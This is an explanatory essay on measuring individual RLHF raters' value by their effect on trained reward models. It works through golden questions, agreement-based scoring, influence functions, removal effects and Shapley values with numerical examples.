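# Valuing individual human raters by their measured effect on trained models

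## Human raters, reward models and what counts as correct feedback

Companies that build AI models pay people, called raters, to judge model outputs or label data, and then train models on the results. Raters differ in how careful they are and how well they know the subject, so a company has reason to ask what each one is worth to it. One way to answer is to measure how much a rater's data changes or improves the trained model. It is unclear whether this identifies the raters who give correct feedback, because it might instead favour those who answer as most others do, or whose answers follow a pattern that a model learns easily.

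Human judgement matters most for tasks whose results no program can check. A computer can run code to see whether it works, but it can't determine which of two condolence letters is kinder. For such tasks, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies two dominant forms of training signal: rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain, and preference comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt.

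### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good example answers, and preference comparisons usually come next. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, illustrate these comparisons with a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology with a reason and a new date, and the other suggests just saying you were busy. The rater picks the apology, and the developer stores both responses and the choice.

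From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, which gives any response a score. Typically this is itself a language model, with a final layer that outputs one number in place of the next word. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the training loss from this formula in a few lines. Take the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the rater actually made, and then take minus its logarithm:

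loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all comparisons. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response already leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2 points. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a comparison pushes on the score difference, equals one minus the probability the reward model assigns to the rater's choice. It is 0.12 when the rater confirms a 2-point lead and 0.88 when the rater contradicts it. The surprising choice therefore pushes about seven times as hard as the expected one, whether or not the rater was right.

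Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a rater perceives each response's true score plus a random error, and picks the response with the higher total. The score function is the same for all raters, so the model can represent disagreement between them only as random error, even when they want different things.

The reward model then stands in for the raters. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unchecked, the language model would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate, so developers add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. In the standard formulation, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) also uses, training maximises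 the expected reward minus a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' output probabilities differ. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the raters' comparisons. With either method, each rater's choices affect the finished model only in combination with everyone else's.

### How developers usually score raters

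Because of that mixing, developers have mostly judged raters by their answers rather than by their effect on the model. A common tool is the known-answer question (or golden question), a task with an established answer that the developer hides among ordinary ones. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) set two criteria for golden questions in preference comparisons. The answer should be certain, since a 50/50 question cannot separate a careless rater from a thoughtful one, and the question should resemble the others, so that raters treat it the same way. To find such questions at scale, they proposed running an existing reward model over the comparisons and keeping those where its predicted preference probability is furthest from one half. On most of six public datasets, the reward model matched the human choice more than 90%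 of the time on the tenth of comparisons where its predictions were most confident.

They then ran an experiment with 90 raters recruited through Prolific. Some of the known-answer questions were disguised ones from this selection, while other, cruder ones simply told the rater which option to pick. Raters who got every disguised question right were more accurate on the remaining work than raters who missed at least one, and this gap was wider than the corresponding gap for the crude questions.

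However, people already agree on most of the comparisons on which a reward model is sure. Passing them is therefore good evidence of attention but rather weak evidence of judgement on hard comparisons, where a good rater would be most valuable. Raters also adapt to the test. If a bonus depends on clearing a threshold, they have an incentive to reduce their effort until they are just above it. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) as the number n of known-answer questions grows. It would shrink exponentially for a rater whose effort stayed fixed above the threshold.

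Where no established answer exists, developers judge raters by their agreement with other raters or with an expert who redoes a sample of their work. Schemes that pay raters by comparison with their peers also rely on agreement. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many expert checks it takes to assess one rater. It models a rater who judges each comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. On three of four public preference datasets, it took 100 to 500 checks to bring the error rates of the assessment down to a reasonable level, because most pairs were close calls on which even careful raters disagree. This estimate is optimistic, since it assumes the expert knows exactly what share of people prefer each response. At 500 checks a week, an expert would redo half the work of a rater who does 1,000 comparisons, and a company might as well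 have the experts do the rating. Far fewer checks were enough on the fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear.

One proposed alternative is to show the same rater some comparisons twice. Under the proposed model, the two answers match with probability 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ allows for honest wavering. This method needs no expert and does not penalise unusual tastes, but it would give a perfect score to a rater who always picks the longer response.

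Judging raters by how often they agree has older and better-known faults. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), point out that two raters who make the same mistake count as agreeing. On a yes-or-no task, two people who are each 80% accurate will both be wrong on 4% of items if their errors are independent, and on more if the same items are hard for both, while two people who are always wrong will agree perfectly. When two raters disagree, the agreement score does not show which one is right.

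*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a statistical method for estimating how often each rater errs when nobody knows the true answers. Its setting was medical, with several doctors taking the same patient's history. The method gives each rater a table of error rates, which lists the probability of each reply for each possible true answer. It can start from provisional answers, such as majority votes, and fill in every rater's table as though those answers were true. It then uses the tables to recompute how probable each answer is, refills the tables, and repeats these steps until the numbers settle.

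The result can overturn a vote. In a worked case from Passonneau and Carpenter, answer 1 is true of 20% of items and answer 2 of the other 80%. Two raters reply 1 and a third replies 2:

| Rater | Reply | Chance of that reply if 1 is true | Chance of that reply if 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Second | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Third | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying how common each answer is by the numbers in its column gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for answer 1 and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for answer 2. Dividing the first result by the sum of the two gives answer 1, the majority's answer, a probability of only 0.11.

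The method does more than take a majority vote, but it still estimates the error tables from the replies themselves. If most raters share a mistake, it will tend to treat that mistake as correct and lower the scores of those who avoided it. Estimates are also unreliable for people who have rated few items. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) fitted such tables to 227 raters and 10,461 comparisons. Mean reliability was 0.646, where random replies would give a third. The lowest scores, below 0.4, belonged mainly to people who had rated very few items, so they reflect a failed estimate more than a bad rater. Training models on the re-estimated preferences, with more weight on those where reliable raters agreed, mostly improved results. On a benchmark of difficult user requests, one model's win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while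 another's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

A company that scores its raters can tie their pay to those scores. Liu and colleagues compared a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. The company incurs a loss because it cannot observe effort directly. This loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n with the bonus and as 1/n with proportional pay, and no other contract improves on the 1/n rate.

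Both contracts work less well when raters can copy answers from an AI assistant. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model an assistant that errs with probability p. A rater who copies it is right with probability 1 − p, so effort earns more only when there is an error to catch. With the simple curves they use for illustration, effort e catches an error with probability e and costs the rater e²/2. A payment of R for each right answer then induces effort of R × p. Holding effort at one half, which costs the rater 0.125, requires an R of 5 if the assistant errs one time in ten and 50 if it errs one time in a hundred.

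Yin and colleagues prove that for linear payments like this one, the cost of sustaining any given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. For any payment that depends only on accuracy, which they say includes known-answer questions and agreement checks, the cost rises without limit as the assistant approaches perfection. They propose having the assistant deliberately show a wrong answer on a random fraction of tasks and paying raters a bonus for correcting it. If raters cannot tell these planted errors from natural ones, their effort depends on that fraction and the bonus rather than on p.

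An answer copied from an AI may be correct and match everyone else's while adding nothing the AI had not already supplied. This is a fair argument for measuring how a rater's data affects the model, beyond whether it is accurate. Yet both of the 2025 papers on monitoring raters dismiss this approach for language models. Because developers pool each person's data with other people's and with AI-generated data, Liu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to assess one rater from the final model's performance alone.

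### What makes a rating correct

Scoring raters for accuracy requires a standard, and their instructions often don't specify one fully. OpenAI told the raters of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. This left open whether raters should judge by the company's standards, the public's or their own. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the answer depends on which of three roles the raters have.

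Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Coyne thinks it is largely up to the company whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. If the company wants neutral, raters who prefer the excited reply are wrong, however many of them there are. Disagreeing with the majority is therefore a mistake only if the majority has understood what the company wants. Known-answer questions written by the designers are a suitable way to test raters in this role. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters for agreement with its own labels, with a soft cut-off of 75%.

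Raters may instead supply evidence, sometimes about a fact, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine. The dose is right or wrong regardless of what the raters think. A rater who disagrees with the majority may therefore be mistaken, or may be the only one who is right, as could happen when a pharmacist disagrees with four laypeople.

At other times the evidence is about what a population thinks. Coyne's example is whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular songs. If 30% of the public finds it offensive, about 30% of a representative panel should too, and a company that dropped those raters for disagreeing would bias its measurement. But if raters are asked whether *most people* would take offence, those who answer yes are wrong, even if they are offended themselves.

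Finally, raters may exercise authority, as a small representative body whose vote settles a question on the company's behalf. For example, they might vote on whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Although the election result is a fact, whether a chatbot should state it is a decision, so a rater who is outvoted has not made a mistake. Coyne advises against using either known-answer questions or agreement scores to assess raters in this role, or when they speak for a population's preferences.

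On this view, feedback is correct if it matches the standard the developer asked raters to apply, whether or not most raters agree with it. Correct feedback often coincides with popular feedback, which matches what most raters say, but only some of these roles give any reason to expect this. Where raters exercise authority, the notion of correctness barely applies to a single vote.

Some ratings may not express any view. Survey researchers have long found that people readily answer questions on which they hold no opinion. Starting from this finding, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets with 100-point scales for cases where one person had rated the same or a very similar item more than once. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs in one dataset and 240 of 673 in the other. One rater gave the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with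 a stock greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm, and a reworded version 0.

Less consistent raters scored content as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for inconsistent choices by treating someone who picks A three times in four as having a weak preference, which training can use. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for real but unsettled preferences. They reject it for ratings of a greeting, which gives raters nothing to be unsure about, and for ratings that change with the wording of a prompt. Their evidence applies less directly to comparisons, since ratings on a 100-point scale are more prone to drift than choices between two responses, and they grant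 that clear differences in quality probably produce stable choices. The consistent raters were also harsher, but that doesn't show they were right about harm. Still, ordinary training gives a rating that reflects no real preference the same weight as a considered one.

### Moving the model, improving it, and being right

In the medicine example, suppose four raters in five favour a fluent answer with the wrong dose, while a pharmacist picks the plain answer with the right one. Suppose also that the same pool of raters labelled the test set, the held-out examples on which the company scores its model. A rater's unsigned effect is how far their data moves the model, in any direction. The pharmacist's is large because their choices contradict the reward model. The signed effect is how much the data improves or worsens the model's score on the test set. The pharmacist's is negative because most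 of the raters who labelled the test set chose the wrong dose. A rater who chose the fluent answer moves the model only slightly and raises its score a little, despite being wrong. If pharmacists had checked the test set, the signs would be reversed.

A company that pays raters for how much they change the model would therefore pay the pharmacist well, but it would pay a saboteur just as well. If it pays for gains on the test set, pay depends on who supplied the test answers. Such a scheme also favours feedback with a pattern the model can easily learn, such as a steady preference for longer responses, while a subtle and correct judgement may barely affect the score. Most people would want to pay raters for being right, which is harder to observe than a change in the model or a gain on the test set. The question is when, if ever, paying raters by their signed effect amounts to paying them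 for being right.

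## Measuring one rater's effect by retraining and by influence functions

The direct way to find a rater's signed effect is to train the model twice, once on all the data and once on everything except that rater's contributions, and to score both versions on the same test set. The removal effect is the difference:

removal effect = test loss without the rater's data − test loss with it

Since loss measures error, a positive removal effect means that the rater's data helped.

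In an example with three raters, A and B report 1, C reports 0, and the model is the mean of their reports, 2/3. The test set is one expert answer, 1, and the loss is the squared error, (2/3 − 1)² = 0.111. Without A, the mean falls to 1/2 and the loss rises to 0.25, so A's removal effect is 0.25 − 0.111 = +0.139, and B's is the same. Without C, the mean rises to 1 and the loss falls to 0, so C's removal effect is −0.111.

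### Choices behind the number

With real preference data, the company has to decide which model to score. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores the reward model by its loss on held-out comparisons. Suppose the reward model scores the better response in one test comparison 2 points above the other, but only 1.5 points above it when trained without a certain rater. Removing the rater raises the loss on that comparison from 0.127 to 0.201, so the rater gets credit for the difference of 0.074.

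Users, however, talk to the language model, and a reward model that does slightly better on held-out comparisons does not necessarily produce a better language model. Measuring each rater's effect on the language model itself takes a full run of reinforcement learning per rater. The effect is also harder to trace, because in reinforcement learning the language model trains on responses it wrote itself. Removing one rater's choices shifts the reward scores, which changes the responses the model writes and therefore the rest of its training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) analyses learners whose later data depend on what they have already learned, and counts this change in the data as part of the effect. A calculation that holds the original run's data fixed leaves it out. Reward models and direct preference optimization are easier cases, since both can learn from a fixed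 set of comparisons.

The choice of test set can reverse the assessment of a rater, as it did in the pharmacist's case. If the expert in the three-rater example had answered 0, A and B would each have a removal effect of −0.194 and C one of +0.556. Min and colleagues make use of this dependence. To find rater choices that favoured length, they built a test set of 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred response was both short and helpful. To find choices that favoured flattery, they used 171 comparisons in which the preferred response was helpful and objective.

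Even without such targeting, the mix of topics in the test set affects how raters rank. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) studied 380 crowdworkers who had written examples for MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence agrees with another, contradicts it or does neither. Workers whose examples improved the model on fiction and face-to-face conversation tended to make it worse on travel writing, government documents and letters, and vice versa, so a test set with more fiction would have ranked the same people differently.

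Training is also partly random. It usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Suppose test loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a rater's true effect on it is 0.002. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of 0.014, seven times the effect. It would take 200 pairs of runs to reduce the standard error of the average difference to 0.001, half the effect.

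*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) defines the target as the expected effect of removal, averaged over training randomness. Pairing the runs with and without the removed data, so that both start from the same weights and see examples in the same order, should cancel some of the noise. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a check using paired runs on a small text dataset. Measuring the effects of just 50 examples with 50 paired seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices) took 2,550 training runs.

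An average removal effect can also give a rater little credit for data that makes a model's predictions more consistent between training runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) describe a small regression problem in which removing one data point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

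*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead fixes all the randomness in training and estimates how one specific model would have behaved without certain data. This suits a developer who wants to know why a released model misbehaves. For setting raters' pay, averaging over seeds seems fairer, because raters have no control over the seed and *f-INE* (2025) shows that influence scores from different seeds can be inconsistent.

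Finally, the company has to decide whether to divide each rater's effect by their number of ratings. Someone who has done 5,000 comparisons will usually have a larger total effect, good or bad, than someone who has done 50 of the same quality. The total is the natural basis for payment, and the effect per comparison is better for judging skill. But each further rating on a well-covered topic tends to add less than the one before, so a prolific rater's average falls even if the quality holds up, and an average over a handful of ratings is mostly noise.

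How closely a worker's effect on the model tracks the number of examples they wrote depends on the data. Among the MultiNLI workers, the number of examples did not predict influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 of the 392,702 examples, and the paper is inconsistent about whether those examples helped. According to the main text, removing them made the model worse, but according to the appendix, including them lowered performance on many genres.

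Koh and colleagues found a different pattern in a dataset about whether chemicals cause diseases, which 28 automatic rules had labelled. A rule's influence increased with the number of sentences it labelled, but not with its accuracy. This was at least partly because each rule could give only one answer, always "yes" or always "no", so removing a rule that labelled many sentences changed the balance between the two. Any scheme that pays raters for their effect without correcting for volume could likewise reward them for labelling more.

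A company that records who supplied each comparison can in principle judge one rater from a model trained on pooled data, though Liu and colleagues thought this nearly impossible. The difficulty is the amount of computation required. Koh and colleagues could retrain once for every crowdworker because their model was a simple logistic regression. Doing the same with a large reward model, 380 raters and 50 seeds would take 19,050 training runs.

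### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates removal effects from a single trained model. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. Training on n examples finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ). Instead of deleting an example z outright, Koh and Liang give it a small extra weight ε and ask where the minimum moves:

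θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/n. At a minimum the slope is zero:

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Now differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term gives H, the matrix of second derivatives of R (its curvature, or Hessian), times the speed at which the minimum moves. The second term gives the gradient of the loss on z:

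H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Multiplying by −1/n gives the estimated shift in the parameters when z is deleted. By the chain rule, the resulting change in test loss is this shift times the gradient of the test loss:

estimated removal effect = (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here a positive number means z helped. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign and no 1/n because it describes the effect of adding weight to z. Min and colleagues follow the same convention, so in their work a positive score marks a harmful comparison.

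In the three-rater example, the loss on a report y is (θ − y)², with gradient 2(θ − y) and curvature 2. The test gradient is 2(2/3 − 1) = −2/3. A's own gradient is also −2/3, so the estimate for A is 1/3 × (−2/3) × 1/2 × (−2/3) = +0.074, and B's is the same. C's gradient is 4/3, which gives −0.148. These estimates have the right signs, but A's is only about half the exact value of +0.139, and C's estimated harm is twice A's estimated help, although the exact harm is smaller than the exact help.

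The formula becomes easier to read for preference comparisons if the reward model is linear, meaning that it scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. The Bradley-Terry loss then has the same form as logistic regression, which Koh and Liang work through. Write x for the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and p for the probability the model gives to the rater's choice:

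estimated removal effect = (1/n) (1 − p_test) (1 − p) x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x

The factor 1 − p is the slope of the loss, so a surprising choice has more influence than an expected one, whether that influence is helpful or harmful. The last part of the formula compares the training comparison with the test comparison. Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as a measure of the other examples' resistance to the removal of this one. Resistance is low when few other examples involve the same features, so the only rater of drug questions has more influence per choice than one of hundreds who rate emails.

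The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), and that training has reached that point. It also treats deleting an example as a small change. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate these conditions. Their loss surfaces often curve downwards or are flat in some directions, and flat directions leave H without an inverse. Developers also rarely train a network all the way to the lowest point.

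Koh and Liang make H invertible by damping, which means adding a large enough constant λ to its diagonal. According to earlier work that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, the formula no longer estimates the removal effect after such repairs.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a more favourable account. They prove, under assumptions that do not include convexity, that after long enough training an influence function approximates the derivative of the actual training process. This gives some reason to use the formula on neural networks, though experiments are needed to establish how well its estimates match retraining.

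### Why the estimates sum to zero

The three estimates in the example, +0.074, +0.074 and −0.148, add up to exactly zero, while the exact removal effects add up to +0.167. Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019), in *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*, proposed paying people in proportion to the influence of their data, and found that this happens whatever the data. At an exact minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the training examples sum to zero. The formula multiplies every one of those gradients by the same quantity, (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹, so the estimates sum to zero as well. There is also an intuitive reason. Giving every example 1% more weight would leave the minimum where it is, so the effects of all those small increases have to cancel. (If training also penalises large parameters, the cancellation is exact only when each example's loss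 includes a share of the penalty.)

Pay in proportion to these estimates is therefore zero-sum. C loses whatever A and B earn, and if the expert had answered 0, C's gain would have come from A and B. A company could add a flat wage so that nobody's pay is negative, but the influence scores would still only move money between raters, and the total would be the same for an excellent pool of raters as for a poor one.

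Richardson and colleagues trace the problem to the terms that the first-order estimate drops. Deleting an example removes its curvature along with its gradient, and the test loss is itself curved. With u for H⁻¹ ∇L(z) and H_z for the curvature of the loss on z alone, their corrected parameter shift is

Δθ = (1/n) u + (1/n²) H⁻¹ H_z u

and the corrected estimate is

estimated removal effect = (∇L(test) + ½ H_test Δθ)ᵀ Δθ

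For A, u is −1/3, and H_z equals H because all three raters have the same curvature. The shift is −1/9 − 1/27 = −0.148, where the true shift is −0.167. Applying their formula to all three raters gives:

| Rater | Exact removal effect | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.139 | +0.074 | +0.121 |
| B | +0.139 | +0.074 | +0.121 |
| C | −0.111 | −0.148 | −0.110 |
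| Sum | +0.167 | 0 | +0.132 |

They also compared both estimates with exact removal on five public regression datasets and one they generated, each time with 1,000 data providers and 200 test points:

| Dataset | Relative error, first-order | Relative error, second-order | Reduction in absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated linear data | 0.48% | 0.0000014% | about 150,000-fold |
| Red wine | 1.6% | 0.011% | 312-fold |
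| White wine | 2.3% | 0.013% | 53-fold |
| Air quality | 1.1% | 0.0008% | 227-fold |
| Crime | 16% | 0.27% | 28-fold |
| Parkinson's disease | 3.5% | 0.25% | 2.4-fold |

Except on the crime data, the first-order errors are small compared with a typical individual's effect, but they can still add up to a wrong total. A typical individual's effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the pool grows. Helpful and harmful effects nearly cancel, so the average effect shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/n². The first-order error also shrinks in proportion to 1/n², so it doesn't become negligible relative to the average effect as the pool grows.

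Even with the correction, the total is close to zero in a large pool. With 300 raters instead of three, 200 reporting 1 and 100 reporting 0, the exact removal effects sum to only +0.0007, about the effect of a single rater who reported 1. When no single rater makes much difference, paying by removal effect is nearly zero-sum however accurately the company measures it, so the company would have to set the overall level of pay by some other rule.

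Richardson and colleagues also consider paying each person, as their data arrive, for how much those data improve on the model trained on all earlier data. These payments add up to the whole improvement, but people who arrive early tend to earn more than people who supply the same data later. The Shapley value removes this dependence on timing by averaging each person's contribution over every possible order of arrival. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) applies it to training data.

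### Adding up a rater's items

Most raters supply hundreds or thousands of comparisons. The first-order estimate of the change in test loss for a group of comparisons is the sum of the estimates for each one, so a company can compute one score per comparison, store it, and add up each rater's scores.

Summing the effects of a rater's items ignores how those items reinforce one another. Suppose the same person submitted reports A and B. Removing both leaves only C's 0, so the loss becomes 1 and the exact removal effect is 1 − 0.111 = +0.889. The two first-order estimates sum to +0.148, a sixth of that. Even the two exact effects sum to only +0.278, because each is measured with the other report still in the training data.

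Koh and colleagues analyse the gap with a one-step Newton approximation, which uses the curvature of the remaining data in place of H. In the example, the summed estimate moves the mean by −2/9. The remaining data have only a third of the original curvature, so the Newton step is three times as long, −2/3, and correctly takes the mean to zero. For a rater who submitted many copies of one example, Koh and colleagues show that the first-order estimate of the change in a prediction is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the copies' share of the curvature in that example's direction. The factor is 1.01 if the share is 1%, and 10 if it is 90%.

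Adding up item scores therefore undervalues specialists. A pharmacist who supplies nearly all the comparisons about medicines could be worth far more than the sum of their item scores, because no other rater's data could replace theirs. If the same rater were one of fifty pharmacists in the pool, the sum would be roughly accurate.

Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data on which the summed estimate and the Newton approximation had opposite signs. On their real datasets, the sums generally underestimated the benefit of helpful groups but ranked groups in nearly the right order, so the sums may be good enough for ranking raters even where they would set the wrong pay. The models were logistic regressions, though, and the Newton step requires a new curvature matrix for each rater, which would take a lot of computation for a much larger model.

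### Computing influence for large models

For a large model, the main obstacle is computing H⁻¹. The reward model of Min and colleagues is a version of Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, so its full curvature matrix would have eight billion rows and eight billion columns. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix. They solve for the single vector H⁻¹ ∇L(test) by repeatedly multiplying H by vectors, which takes only gradient-like computations. Each training example's influence is then one dot product with that vector. Pay depends only on the total loss on the test set, so the same vector works for every rater.

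Low-rank fine-tuning shrinks the problem further. It freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added alongside them, which left about 42 million trainable numbers. The gradient of a single comparison still took up 160 megabytes, or 2.4 terabytes for the 15,000 comparisons in each training set. Min and colleagues therefore shuffle each gradient's entries, apply a random projection and sum the results in equal bins. This reduces each gradient to 256 kilobytes and the whole set to about 4 gigabytes. The compression roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, which are all their method needs to estimate influence.

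That method is DataInf. It begins by building the curvature out of the training gradients themselves, with damping λ, and then takes a shortcut by averaging the inverses of many simple matrices instead of inverting their average. The two are not equal. The average of 1 and 3 is 2, whose inverse is 0.5, but the inverses of 1 and 3 average 0.67. In return, each simple matrix has an inverse that can be written down directly. With g for the test gradient and v for the gradient of a training comparison, the score is proportional to

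g·v − the average over all training comparisons d of (g·v_d)(v_d·v) / (λ + v_d·v_d)

The first term is the overlap between the comparison and the test set. The second term subtracts the part of that overlap in directions the training data already cover.

EK-FAC keeps more of the true curvature. It treats each layer separately and replaces the layer's curvature matrix with a product of two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 34 million in total. The "E" stands for a correction that needs another pass over the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues consider this family the most faithful in theory of the three they compared, but they left out the correction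 because it did not clearly improve their results.

TracIn estimates an example's influence by following the training run, without using curvature. A training step on example z changes the test loss by roughly minus the learning rate (the size of the step) times the dot product of the loss gradients for z and the test example. TracIn adds up these changes over saved copies of the model to estimate z's total effect on the test loss. Sindlinger and colleagues tested a simpler variant that compares gradients only in the finished model.

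Koh and Liang show that ignoring curvature can give misleading influence estimates. They trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and examined one test image of a 7. Many of the 7s in the training data hurt the model's prediction on that image, but without H⁻¹ in the calculation, every 7 seemed to help and every 1 seemed to hurt, because all pixel values are positive and any two images overlap. A rater score with this flaw would reward people for giving the same answers as the test set on similar-looking items, whether or not their data improved the model.

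TRAK uses random projection, as Min and colleagues do, and usually averages over several trained models. Because the projection is random, the scores would vary somewhat even if the company never retrained anything. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) separates this noise from the randomness of training. The usual way to reduce the noise is to repeat the calculation and average the results, which takes more computation.

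Some implementations also scale every gradient to the same length, as Sindlinger and colleagues did, to stop a few extreme examples from dominating. Scaling is reasonable when searching for the examples most relevant to an output, but the scaled scores are a poor basis for pay because they no longer estimate a change in loss and their sum over a rater's items has no clear meaning.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) made it practical to differentiate through the training of models with up to two billion parameters, and MAGIC uses this technique to calculate influence. Training is a series of small updates, each of which depends on the weights of the examples in its batch. MAGIC starts from the finished model's test loss and works backwards through these updates. At each step it calculates how a slight change in each example's weight would have altered the final loss,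 then adds up each example's contributions across steps. To save memory, it stores only a few intermediate states and recomputes the rest.

The result is the exact derivative for that run, and it doesn't require a convex loss or a fully trained model. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data, the predictions matched retraining almost perfectly for an image classifier and a two-billion-parameter language model, while TRAK and EK-FAC predicted poorly. They did not test a reward model.

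One backward pass takes about as much compute as three to five training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom ran a separate pass for every test example, which takes a lot of compute when the test set is large. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that a single pass can measure any weighted sum of test losses, such as the total loss on a test set, because differentiation is linear. A company could therefore score all 380 raters in the earlier example with the compute of about five training runs instead of 381, or about 250 instead of 19,050 if it averaged over 50 seeds.

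The estimate requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it was enough to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the estimate then leaves out the effect of the data used in those steps. The estimate is also first-order, and its accuracy declined as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, so it would be least reliable for a rater who supplied a large share.

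The scores can cancel even when they are exact. Chen and colleagues observed that the influences of all the training examples on a given test example average nearly zero, even in neural networks that may not have reached an exact minimum. Pay based on these influences would again be close to zero-sum.

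## Dividing credit among raters with the Shapley value

Removal effects undervalue raters who duplicate one another's work. Suppose the earlier pool had only A and B, without C, and both report the expert's answer of 1. If A leaves, the model still predicts 1 from B's report, so A's removal effect is zero. B's is zero for the same reason. A company that paid by removal effect would pay neither rater, even though their reports produced a perfect model.

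Bai and Zhi (2026) work out the general case in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* In their model, the training data fall into groups, and a single example from a group teaches everything that group can teach. Suppose ten raters all teach a reward model the same thing about emails, one pharmacist teaches it about medicines, and each topic adds 0.10 to the test score. The pharmacist's removal effect is 0.10, and each email rater's is zero. The Shapley value instead divides the credit for emails equally among the ten email raters, so each gets 0.01, and the pharmacist still gets 0.10.

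### The formula, worked by hand

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from a joint venture. Any set of raters is called a coalition, and a utility function v gives each coalition a number. Here v is the fall in test loss when the company trains on that coalition's data instead of on no data at all. A rater's Shapley value is the change in v when that rater joins, averaged over all n! orders in which the raters could join:

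φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum over all orders of [v(raters before i, plus i) − v(raters before i)]

In the email case, only the first of the ten to join changes the score, and each of them comes first in a tenth of the orders.

Applying the formula to A, B and C requires a prediction for the case with no data. If that default is 0.5, its squared error is 0.25, and v is 0.25 minus the coalition's squared error:

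| Coalition | Prediction | Squared error | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A, or B, or A and B | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −0.75 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
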